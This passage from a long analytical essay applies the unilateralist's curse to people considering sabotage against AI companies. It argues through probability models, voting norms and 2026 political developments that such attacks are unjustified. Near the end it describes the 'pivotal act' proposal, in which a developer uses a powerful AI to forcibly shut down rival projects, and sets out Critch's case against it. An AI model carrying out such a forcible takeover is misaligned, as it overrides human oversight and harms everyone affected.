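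Asilomar shows that people can escape a unilateralist situation without a government forcing them to. But the researchers could identify one another, discuss the problem openly and wait a few months without losing much. People thinking about attacks can't identify one another or talk openly, and those who expect catastrophe soon will feel that they can't wait.

The microbiologists proceeded by consensus. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a person in a unilateralist situation should promote a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. A majority vote in effect follows the group's middle estimate instead of its highest, which is why it produced so few mistakes in the earlier examples. It can also reduce biases that many members have, as long as those biases are partly independent.

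Potential saboteurs can't hold such a vote, for much the same reasons that they can't deliberate, but they could imagine one. Under the third norm, a person acts only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would approve. This requires no communication, and it would work as well as a real vote if everyone predicted the others' opinions correctly.

Someone who tries to guess the group's judgment may get it wrong because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Suppose a hundred people consider an act whose true value, V*, is −2. In a group that large, the middle estimate will be close to −2, and the act would lose a real vote overwhelmingly. Each person tries to guess the middle estimate, but their guess is biased towards their own estimate.

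| How far each person's guess is pulled towards their own estimate | Chance that at least one person acts |
|---|---|
| Not at all | almost zero |
| Halfway | 0.3% |
| Three quarters of the way | 32% |
| All the way | 90% |

An imagined vote can therefore work despite a good deal of bias, but it doesn't protect someone who assumes everyone shares their opinion. Bostrom and colleagues similarly say that the norm helps if the most hopeful people realise that they are unusual. Someone who discusses AI only with people as angry as themselves will find it hard to realise that their own views are unusual. They may imagine a vote among the people they hear from every day, who are a small and unrepresentative part of those who fear AI.

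### Who gets a vote?

Suppose a thousand people can carry out an act with V* = −2. On average, about 23 of them will wrongly favour it. If those 23 form a militant cell and vote unanimously to attack, they haven't avoided the unilateralist's curse, even if they think they have. The cell is still one agent acting against the judgment of the other 977, who had no vote. Its members joined because they had high estimates, so their unanimity is almost no evidence about V*.

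The norm forbids an attack by a cell only if the reference group, meaning the people who get a vote, is wide. Bostrom and colleagues give the vote to those "capable of undertaking the initiative". If that means everyone who could take part in an attack, the cell is heavily outvoted. If it means only people who are ready to attack, the cell's members are the only voters and the norm permits the attack.

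One reason to defer to a wide group is that people who can't carry out an initiative may be just as good at judging it. Another is fairness to those who bear the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could each take an action that would affect millions of people. Two of the three favour it, while almost all of the millions think it would do more harm than good. A vote among the three would approve the action, but it might seem morally better to ask everyone.

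"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also points out that ability can depend on opinion. Some people can't undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out tilts the vote towards those who liked the idea enough to prepare. This fits sabotage very well, since nearly everyone who rejects violence never prepares for it, so a vote among those with the means would exclude most of the people who have already decided against it.

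Another argument favours a smaller group, limited to those who would accept its decision. Suppose that five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to vote and abide by the result. The fifth wants a vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever happens. The four are giving up some freedom to decide, and it seems unfair for the fifth to influence their choices without doing the same. Excluding it would also give nations a reason to accept the results. Bostrom and colleagues leave the matter unresolved, but note that their original wording has the advantage that those able to act are often easy to identify. Sabotage lacks this advantage because nobody knows who could carry it out. The argument for exclusion also counts against giving a militant cell a say, since its members would probably attack even if they lost a wider vote.

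Someone who fears extinction is most likely to accept the AI safety movement's judgment, and the movement clearly opposes sabotage. Transformer reports that the vast majority of AI activists condemn violence, and several groups forbid their members to do anything illegal. But the movement is small and rather uniform. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 with at most a couple of hundred participants, mostly men and nearly all white. It also cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts on the community's biggest mistakes, in which "being too insular" was one of the main complaints.

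A wider group would include the people who work at AI companies, as well as their neighbours and customers. In the 2023 argument about blockading OpenAI, also titled *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action*, Alistair asked whether the critic would agree with the majority of "OpenAI people" that direct action was a bad idea. The critic was unsure but leaned against direct action, without saying whether the staff's opinion should count. Staff are a tiny minority of the people AI affects, so counting their opinion need not let them block every protest against their company. They are also the people an attack might injure, so a vote that left them out would be hard to defend.

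A wider group won't necessarily give a more peaceful answer. Transformer contrasts the online jokes and applause for the attack on Sam Altman's home with the quick condemnation from people who worked on AI. But people who post jokes about an attack aren't a representative sample of the public, and joking about an attack is very different from voting for arson after careful thought. A public majority for sabotage seems very unlikely, given that nonviolent tactics got far more support than violent ones in the 33-country survey described earlier.

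A person considering sabotage probably doesn't need to know which wide group to defer to, because the movement, the public and the whole set of people able to attack would almost certainly all reject the plan. Only a group chosen because it already agrees with the person would approve, and choosing a group for that reason amounts to deciding alone.

### Are the institutions captured or too slow?

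Someone might accept all this but reply that deference makes sense only if the institutions work. If AI companies have bought the politicians, or if laws will come too late to prevent the catastrophe, then deferring to the law means accepting the companies' decision.

This would have seemed a fair description of the United States Congress in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senator Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), thought it fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel".

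There was also evidence of industry influence. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. A draft law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop.

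However, the industry has not been getting its way. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the leaked draft after safety campaigners attacked it. By Gage's figures, pro-industry campaign groups spent $27.9 million on the November elections, while groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. Most of the Republicans backed by AI campaign groups lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Republicans lost heavily almost everywhere, so this doesn't prove that voters were punishing the industry, but it does show that the industry's money wasn't enough to elect most of these candidates.

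*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters also decided some questions directly, siding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000, voters removed the mayor and two commissioners for backing a billion-dollar data center planned by Meta. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into its charter. The votes were about worries such as electricity costs and local control, which Betz (2026) mentions in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, rather than extinction. But they stopped or threatened more construction than any lone attacker could, and nobody was hurt.

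California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three serious federal bills in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their systems' capabilities grow.

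None of the three has passed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, forecasts a strong law in early 2027 because Democrats will control both houses, but the president would still have to sign it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. Gains can also be lost. Transformer notes that the Trump administration cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Its article quotes a campaigner who takes hope from the British movement against the slave trade, but that movement took two decades to win its first major law.

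The charge of capture therefore looks weak in late 2026, but the charge of slowness is much stronger. Someone who expects superhuman AI within a year or two can reasonably doubt that any of these laws will come in time. A national law would also fall short of the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

But slow lawmaking justifies an attack only if the attack would bring a lasting halt sooner, and the earlier evidence suggests that it wouldn't. The objection also confuses AI regulation with ordinary criminal law. Laws against arson and assault are much older than the AI industry, and its lobbyists didn't write them. A person can think Congress is hopeless on AI and still have no reason to think the law against arson is corrupt.

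People misjudge institutions just as they misjudge attacks. In September a person could have read that Congress was far from acting and concluded that it never would. By December three strong bills were under discussion and voters had changed the membership of Congress. Among people who fear AI, those most inclined to attack will often be those most pessimistic about politics, and some of that pessimism is likely to be mistaken.

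### What the person can still do

Deference norms restrict what a person does alone, but the person can still work as hard as they like to change other people's minds. They can also argue against the current law and help change it.

When Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, Beyer invited "further constructive feedback and discussion" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anyone who thinks 18 months is too long can tell the sponsors. Residents can also organise local ballot measures, as people in ten states did, or stand for office.

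Other people work from the inside, such as the researchers Transformer describes who took jobs in AI companies' safety teams, in government or at think tanks. Critics who fear that companies use such work to look responsible while carrying on as before can protest instead. Michaël Trazzi found a single day's demonstration too easy to ignore, so he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. That was drastic, but he risked only his own health. Customers, employees and investors can also put pressure on a company, and according to Transformer they have more leverage than researchers who write papers.

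All of these courses can fail, and some could do harm, but like the protests discussed earlier, most need other people's agreement to have much effect. They may also make violence less tempting. Transformer argues that organising gives angry people a more structured outlet, and notes that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to the violence one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The comparison is some evidence for this, though oil executives may have been better protected or less well known than AI executives.

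### If only some people comply

The norms are meant to lift the curse if everyone follows them, but not everyone will. The table shows what happens among a thousand naive people when a random subset adopts a deference norm and never acts.

| Share who never act | Harmful act goes ahead (V* = −2) | Harmful act goes ahead (V* = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | 74% |
| Half | almost 100% | 49% |
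| 90 percent | 90% | 13% |
| 99 percent | 21% | 1.3% |

Partial compliance helps a lot with the worse act, but it achieves almost nothing with the milder one until nearly everybody complies, because a hundred people who still decide for themselves are enough to make that act very likely.

Compliance in real life is unlikely to be random. The people who find it easiest to promise never to attack anyone are those who would never have done it. If only they comply, the risk doesn't fall, and for the worse act it stays at 74 percent even if 99 percent of the group makes the promise. A movement whose members nearly all renounce violence may be no safer than one that has never discussed it, unless the few who are tempted also renounce it.

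For the same reason, whether a tempted person defers matters far more than it may seem. With V* = −3 and a thousand people, in nearly half the cases where anyone would act, exactly one person would. If that person defers, the harm doesn't happen, even if nobody else changes their behaviour.

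## What if people's errors are shared, or their silence has other causes?

So far, each person who declines to attack has mostly counted as a separate judge who weighed the act and found it harmful. Real refusals may carry much less information, because people who read the same writers tend to make the same mistakes, and someone can avoid violence for reasons unrelated to whether it would slow AI.

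### Errors from a common source

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even votes cast by secret ballot aren't independent if the voters share evidence, concepts and methods. Likewise, people who tell nobody about their plans don't reach independent judgments if they have all read the same forum.

To see how this affects the curse, split each person's error into a part that everyone shares, S, and a private part, e:

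d = √0.5 × S + √0.5 × e.

If S and e each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the total error is as large as before, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a thousand people can each carry out an act with V* = −3. Someone does so if S plus the largest private error exceeds 3/√0.5, or about 4.24. The largest of a thousand private errors averages 3.24, so S typically has to be above 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. Allowing for variation in the largest private error raises the chance that someone acts to 17 percent, compared with 74 percent when errors are independent.

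| Event | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 1,000 people acts (V* = −3) | 74% | 17% |
| At least one of 5 people acts (V* = −1) | 58% | 41% |
| At least one of 1,000 people acts (V* = −1) | almost 100% | 96% |
| The majority of a very large group favours the act (V* = −1) | almost never | 8% |

Shared errors therefore weaken the conclusion about groups, greatly for very harmful acts but hardly at all for mildly harmful ones in a large group. Each person is still as likely as before to favour the act, so the average number in favour stays at 1.35 in a thousand when V* = −3. But support becomes more clustered. When at least one person is in favour, the average number in favour is about two if errors are independent and about eight if they are correlated. If each of them carried out a separate attack, the average number of attacks would be the same as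 before, but they would come in occasional waves separated by long quiet periods.

In the last row, adding voters cancels out their private errors but leaves the shared one, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared error alone is large enough to make the act look good. A million voters then do slightly worse than three people with independent errors, who would be wrong about 7 percent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if shared circumstances can make most voters wrong at once, no number of extra voters brings the majority's error rate down to zero. It also estimates that if the correctness of any two votes has a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

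The 8 percent depends on the bell curve as well as on the correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can differ widely in accuracy. It also describes Krishna Ladha's 1992 result that a majority drawn from groups that tend to err in opposite directions can be more accurate than one whose members err independently. This is a reason to consult people with different backgrounds.

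A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* shows how a headcount can mislead. Suppose 90 percent of a population take their opinion on some question from a single guru. The other 10 percent follow many different gurus, and all of them think the first guru is wrong. By a simple count, anyone who acts on the minority's view is a unilateralist, although the minority's agreement may be better evidence. The commenter borrows a rule from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that when forecasters who rarely agree do agree, we should be more confident in what they say.

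Shared error is a fair worry about the AI safety movement. Many of its members learned both their fear of AI and their case against violence from the same few writers, so a thousand refusals to attack may reflect only a few independent judgments. People outside the movement have different sources and also reject attacks, but many of them see no catastrophe to prevent, so their refusal is weaker evidence about whether an attack would help prevent one.

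None of this helps a lone dissenter much if they learned from those same writers, because the dissenter has the shared error too. As in the earlier threshold calculation, suppose that V* was as likely to be positive as negative before anyone looked at the evidence, with a variance of 1. The middle estimate in a very large group is −1, and one member's own estimate is +1. If errors were independent, that member should conclude that V* is −1. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess is about −0.67. The member's own estimate is the group's view plus a private error, so it adds nothing once the group's view is known.

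If an outsider's errors are of ordinary size and independent of the group's, their best guess from the same two estimates would be −0.25. That is still a reason to hold back, but a much weaker one.

### What inaction proves

Most people who could attack an AI company would not do so even if they thought it would save the world. They are afraid of prison, or can't bring themselves to hurt anyone, or have children to look after. Their inaction looks the same as that of someone who has concluded that an attack would do harm.

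A person's refusal to act is weaker evidence of harm if they would probably have held back anyway. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 75 percent of the time. Let w be the chance that someone whose evidence favours the act would carry it out. A person then holds back with probability 1 − 0.75w if the act is good and 1 − 0.25w if it is harmful. When w is 1, these probabilities are 25 and 75 percent, so each refusal triples the odds that the act is harmful. When w is 0.01, they are 99.25 and 99.75 percent, so each refusal raises the odds by only about half a percent.

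Someone whose own evidence favours the act starts out 75 percent confident that it is good. The table shows how confident they should be after learning that a hundred other people have held back, if those people's evidence is independent.

| Share of people in favour who would still hold back | Confidence that the act is good |
|---|---|
| None | almost zero |
| 90 percent | 1.5% |
| 99 percent | 64% |
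| 99.9 percent | 74% |

In the bottom row, a hundred refusals are very weak evidence. Such evidence does add up, and a thousand refusals would lower the 64 percent to 2 percent. But only people who considered an attack and reached their own view of it count toward the thousand.

The bottom two rows may be the realistic ones. *Understanding political radicalization*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko as saying that "99 percent of those with radical ideas never act". That is close to the quantity the example needs, though it is a round number and covers radical ideas of every kind. Some of the 99 percent may hold back because they doubt violence would work, and their restraint would still be informative.

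Surveys show a similar gap. In *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) found that 35.6 percent of 8,248 American adults thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of twenty political aims. According to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026), 32.1 percent of strong Democrats in the same survey and 52.2 percent of supporters of the Make America Great Again movement in the Republican Party held this view, but fewer than 2 percent of either group were very or completely willing to damage property themselves.

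The true gap may be smaller. Gallup warns that general questions can overstate support for political violence because many respondents don't have the most extreme acts in mind. Respondents may also hide their own willingness because they feel pressure to give acceptable answers on this topic, as Wintemute and colleagues acknowledge. Still, only a very large distortion would close the gap.

If people stay silent for reasons other than their judgment of the act, the argument is weaker for both the individual and the group. Other people's inaction is then poor evidence of what they believe, and those who would never act whatever they believed don't belong in N, the number of potential actors. If only ten people in a thousand would act on a favourable judgment, the chance that someone carries out an act with V* = −3 falls from 74 percent to 1.3 percent. For V* = −2, it falls from near certainty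 to 21 percent, which is still a high risk for an act that could kill someone.

Squeamishness is a less clear case than fear of prison. V* includes the harm to an attack's victims, so a person who recoils from hurting them may be responding to that harm without having put it into words. Someone who dismisses this reaction in others as weakness may be leaving the harm out of their own estimate of V*.

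Many people who fear AI have argued publicly that violence would damage their cause, so silence isn't the only evidence of what others believe. But the law and concern for reputation affect what people say as well as what they do. Suppose that 90 percent of those who privately think violence would do harm would condemn it in public, and so would 80 percent of those who privately think it would help. A public condemnation would then multiply the odds that the speaker privately thinks violence would do harm by only 9/8.

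This objection is weaker for people who reject violence but have shown that the law alone doesn't stop them. Stop AI's members accepted arrest for blocking doors but still expelled Kirchner. Fear of punishment may explain part of their restraint, since the penalty for arson is far heavier than for blocking a door, but it explains less than it would for someone who has never broken the law.

A reason can be sound even if the person giving it has a motive for giving it. When Yudkowsky argues that a company would replace any researcher or executive it lost, a reader can check that against how companies behave, without knowing what he privately thinks. Someone who dismisses a public condemnation as insincere has a reason to ignore the speaker's opinion, but still has to answer the argument, which may be strong.

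Uninformative silence doesn't count in favour of an attack either. If a person learns that a thousand refusals were all due to fear, they are left with their own estimate and the discouraging evidence on what violence achieves. Nothing in the example suggests that the people who refused secretly agree, though it is easy to infer this from their fear.

### When the highest estimate isn't a mistake

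The model assumes that everyone has the same aim, but people who fear AI may want different things. They may disagree about how much weight to give future generations compared with people alive today, or about whether killing is worse than letting die. If they value the same expected results differently, the highest estimate may contain no error.

Economists model this with the *free driver*, who can cheaply supply something that others want less of but have to live with. The name plays on the *free rider*, who leaves others to pay for something everybody wants. Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) applies the idea to geoengineering. Each country in the model has a preferred amount of cooling, any country can add more at no cost, and nobody can undo it, so the world gets as much cooling as the keenest country wants.

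Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. They get 10, though none of them has misjudged anything. If a country loses 0.75 for each unit above the amount it wants and 0.25 for each unit below, the total loss is 25.5 at 10 units, 4 with no cooling, and 3.75 at 1 unit, which is the best amount.

Weitzman proves that countries could find the best amount by voting. In this example, an increase would need at least three quarters of the votes and a decrease at least one quarter. Four of the five countries would approve going from 0 units to 1, but only three would approve going from 1 to 2, so they would stop at 1. The share needed for an increase is the harm of a unit too much divided by the combined harm of a unit too much and a unit too little. The confidence threshold c in the earlier discussion of extinction is the same ratio, applied to one person's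 confidence instead of a share of voters. The result depends on every country having the same two costs per unit, which Weitzman admits is a very strong assumption. He also notes that the free driver's choice may sometimes be better for the world than no cooling.

Differences in values make it more likely that somebody acts. If these differences spread people's verdicts as widely as factual errors do, the combined standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.41. In a group of a thousand, the chance that somebody takes an act that scores −3 by the group's average values then rises from 74 percent to almost 100 percent. Groups still act too often, but by a different standard. The naive agents of the original model act too often by their own standards and would regret it if they knew the facts, while a free driver may have no regrets because the standards they violate are other people's.

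The advice to the individual is much weaker here. If the others refuse because they have different values, their refusal isn't evidence that the individual has the facts wrong. They can still object that one person has no right to settle a question of values for everyone, but that objection is moral and doesn't depend on probabilities.

Some philosophers think that questions of value have correct answers. If so, a disagreement about values is a sign that somebody is mistaken, and a majority could in principle be more reliable than one person. A vote can be fair even when there is no correct answer, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every jury theorem requires one, because a group can't be good at finding a right answer that doesn't exist.

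The dispute about sabotage seems to be mostly factual, since Yudkowsky's main objection to attacks is that they would fail. A person with unusual values can therefore defer to others about what an attack would cause, then judge that result by their own values.

### Knowing better than the majority

A doctor needn't give up a diagnosis because ten passers-by disagree. Someone with better information than everyone else might also claim the right to keep their own view, and sometimes they would be justified.

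Philosophers who study disagreement usually begin with *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about a question. In a well-known example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have equally good records at this, so Christensen takes the *conciliatory* view that each should become much less confident in their own figure. Defenders of *steadfast* views, such as Thomas Kelly, object that one of the friends may have done the sum correctly, and that a person who has reasoned well from the evidence shouldn't have to give up their conclusion because someone else reasoned badly.

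The steadfast view is less helpful than it sounds to a person planning an irreversible act. It allows someone who reasoned well to stand firm, but someone who reasoned badly also feels sure of having reasoned well. The friends can check their answers with a calculator, but nobody can check whether an attack would help before carrying it out.

The model shows how far someone who really does know more can discount the others. If an expert's errors are half the usual size, their variance is a quarter of the usual, so the expert's estimate should get as much weight as four ordinary people's. A hundred independent people would still easily outweigh the expert, but a very large group whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 deserves only as much weight as two independent people. In the earlier example, where the group's middle estimate is −1 and the outsider's is +1, an outsider with this expertise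 should put the value at about +0.29.

So a true expert with sources of their own can sometimes be right to act against a majority who have all thought about the question in the same way. This is an exception to the advice to individuals, but it hardly affects the conclusion about groups, because a few excellent judges don't stop everyone else from making mistakes.

Few potential saboteurs could meet these conditions. They would need expertise in what an attack would do, which depends mostly on politics, companies and public opinion. An engineer may know far more than the public about how dangerous a new AI system is, but no more than anyone else about how governments react to arson. They would also need to judge their own accuracy correctly. Someone whose errors are the usual size, but who thinks they are half that, will give their own estimate four times the weight it deserves.

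An employee with secret information has a stronger case for acting alone. They might know that their company is about to start something dangerous, and people who don't know this couldn't have considered it when they decided against an attack. The employee could try to imagine how those people would vote if they knew, but it would be far better to tell them, or at least to tell a regulator. If they still oppose an attack after learning the secret, their disagreement with the employee wasn't due to missing information.

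People with the same evidence can also disagree because they started from different assumptions. Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people can't knowingly go on disagreeing requires them to have the same *prior*, the probability each gave to a claim before seeing any evidence. Bostrom and colleagues call that requirement "problematic". Suppose two people see evidence that triples the odds that attacks help. One goes from 50 percent to 75, and the other from 10 percent to 25. Even if each knows the other's figures and finds no fault in the other's reasoning, they will still disagree.

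This removes Aumann's theorem as a reason for a potential saboteur to give way, but the argument doesn't depend on the theorem. In the earlier example, a person with favourable evidence had a prior of 50 percent, and fourteen naive people's refusals reduced the chance that the act was good to one in 1.6 million. With a prior of 90 percent, the chance would still be only about one in 177,000. A different prior therefore makes no practical difference when the others' refusals are informative, but it matters a great deal when they are not, for example because most of the others would have stayed out anyway.

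The origin of an unusual prior also matters. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that a person who rationally keeps one must believe its origin was special, meaning that it was connected to the truth in a way that the origins of other people's priors were not. A person might be able to argue this about a subject they have studied for years. It is much harder to argue about a hope that violence will work if that hope came from a frightening month or from the first forum they happened to find.

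## Are the AI developers themselves acting unilaterally?

Someone planning sabotage could accept the unilateralist's curse and argue that it applies to the AI companies. Several companies can each build a more dangerous system without anyone else's consent. A company that thinks the risk is too high can hold back without stopping the others, so the least worried company sets the pace. The rest of humanity has no say, although it would share the consequences, and if the worst fears are right, nobody could undo them. On this view, the companies violate the principle of conformity first, and a saboteur only enforces the restraint they should have shown.

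The arithmetic supports the charge against the companies. If five of them naively judge a system with V* = −1, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one builds it, and every company that catches up with the leaders raises that figure. The most reckless company might be too incompetent to matter, but a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ("Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?") casts doubt on this. It cites a July 2025 headline about Elon Musk's xAI winning a Defense Department contract while its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler.

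The closest match to the unilateralist's curse is the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If one company releases a dangerous model this way, the public has access to it even if every other company keeps its own private. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible and notes that open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones.

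### A curse or a race?

Bostrom and colleagues did not discuss AI companies in their paper, but others have applied similar reasoning to them. In TIME, Katja Grace compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person in the crowd thinks that sprinting might drown everyone, but also that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than they would.

The sprinter in this story may know that sprinting is bad and do it anyway because of Bob, so they aren't quite a naive agent. In a note to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the curse from cases of self-interest, where people can harm the common good without misjudging anything.

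Matthew Barnett disputed both diagnoses in May 2025, in the discussion under Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly everything. Sharpe had described a trap in which everyone might privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to be the one urging caution. Barnett answered that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, and that the benefits of AI would spread widely, so each company already weighs much of what society would weigh. He argued that companies move fast because they estimate lower risks or higher benefits than their critics do. He added that the curse is a worry mainly when a project's true value is negative, and that regulators who can veto good projects create the same problem in reverse.

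Barnett took this to mean that there was no real curse, only an ordinary disagreement. But ordinary disagreement is enough to produce the curse. If companies honestly differ about the risk and any of them can go ahead, the company with the lowest estimate of the risk decides the outcome. Barnett's account doesn't involve a race, but the curse still applies unless V* is positive.

Another participant defended the view that AI developers are in a race. Each company considers only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already doing, and a small lead can decide whether it makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. Companies can therefore keep accepting small additional risks until the total is higher than any of them would have chosen, and the least worried company raises the baseline risk for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also questions the common intuition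 that the prospect of a large enough shared disaster would restrain the competitors.

Barnett argued that if companies truly wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for it, and as far as he knew none did. That changed in June 2026, when Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for pacing development, and said that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

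The evidence is still mixed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement calls only for the tools to control the pace, not for a pause. One critic quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said the companies "could just stop". In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. But the companies' public position is now much closer to what the race theory predicted than it was when Barnett wrote.

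The beliefs of people inside the companies also suggest a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, said publicly in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A company that employs him in that role can hardly have overlooked the danger. Others sound more like the agents in the model. The philosopher Carlsmith, explaining why he was joining Anthropic, judged that the company probably did more good than harm, but was "less sure than I'd like to be". If a company's founders are acting for the common good and rely on a similar estimate, with the expected benefit just above zero, the curse applies to them directly.

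Some harm might not result from any single decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical case in which one group deploys a system that is harmless by itself but becomes uncontrollable in combination with another group's work. Neither group is solely responsible, much as no single country causes climate change. The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply here, because neither group could cause the outcome alone.

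The answer also depends on the sign of V*. Bostrom, the first author of the paper on the curse, now argues that the gains from building superintelligence promptly could outweigh even a fairly large risk of disaster. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* notes that this analysis counts only the interests of people alive today, and leaving out future generations makes a gamble with extinction look much better. Even so, people who understand the curse well disagree about whether AI development is the kind of initiative it warns against.

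The charge against the companies is still strong. Honest overconfidence and commercial pressure both push them towards building too much too soon, and if V* is negative, the public is right to want a way to stop it.

### Would a lone veto put it right?

A saboteur who tries to stop a project on everyone's behalf claims a veto that anyone else could claim too. If anyone can use it, the person with the lowest opinion of the project decides whether it goes ahead, as with the spoilers described earlier. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* refers to an earlier post on this point, titled "The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse".

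Suppose, in the case most favorable to the veto, that it always works and harms nobody. Five companies can each build a system whose value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Everyone with a veto uses it if they estimate that the system's value is below zero. All estimation errors are independent and normally distributed.

| People with a veto | Harmful system goes ahead | Good system goes ahead | Average result |
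|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | almost always | 0.21 |
| 1 | 9% | 84% | 0.37 |
| 5 | almost never | 42% | 0.21 |
| 20 | almost never | 3% | 0.02 |

One veto helps a lot, which is an argument for a licensing body. With five vetoes, the average result is exactly what it was with none, but the problem is now too few good systems instead of too many harmful ones. With twenty, almost nothing gets built, however good it is.

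Someone who fears extinction will reply that stopping a harmful system is worth losing good ones, and more vetoes are worth having when the potential harm is greater. But the best number is only three if a harmful system is ten times as bad as a good one is good. If it is a million times as bad, the best number is nine, and far more people than that could attempt sabotage.

Unlike this imaginary veto, real sabotage hurts people and probably wouldn't stop development. It therefore creates a second unilateralist situation, largely separate from the first. Even if the companies are overestimating the benefits of AI, a saboteur may still be overestimating the benefits of an attack. The person most optimistic about the attack would still decide whether it happens. If the attack would be equally harmful either way, the chance that someone carries it out is the same whether the companies are reckless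 or careful.

Repeated attacks and rebuilding could also turn into what Bostrom and colleagues call a "costly tug-o-war". The most confident people on each side would then control events, and everyone in between would have less influence than before.

### When a company or a state plans the veto

Some people have wanted the first developer with a safe and very powerful AI to use it to shut down every other project by force, a plan known as a *pivotal act*. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against this in 2022, after meeting at least a dozen people who seriously supported it. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system, but he denied that the first developer would therefore have to stop the others itself. Long before that point, it could show influential and neutral outsiders what its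 technology could do, and they could help bring in regulation.

Critch also thought that the plan would do damage years before anyone carried it out. Other organisations would distrust the team, and its members would come to distrust one another. Rivals who learned of the plan, perhaps from departing staff, would fear for their property and even their safety, and would take more risks to get ahead. If the team built a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly. Critch accepted that humanity might need some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he did not want AI developers to be the ones planning it.

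His argument applies more strongly to a lone saboteur. A company could at least show outsiders new evidence about its systems, but outsiders would learn nothing new about AI from an attack that caused the same fear.

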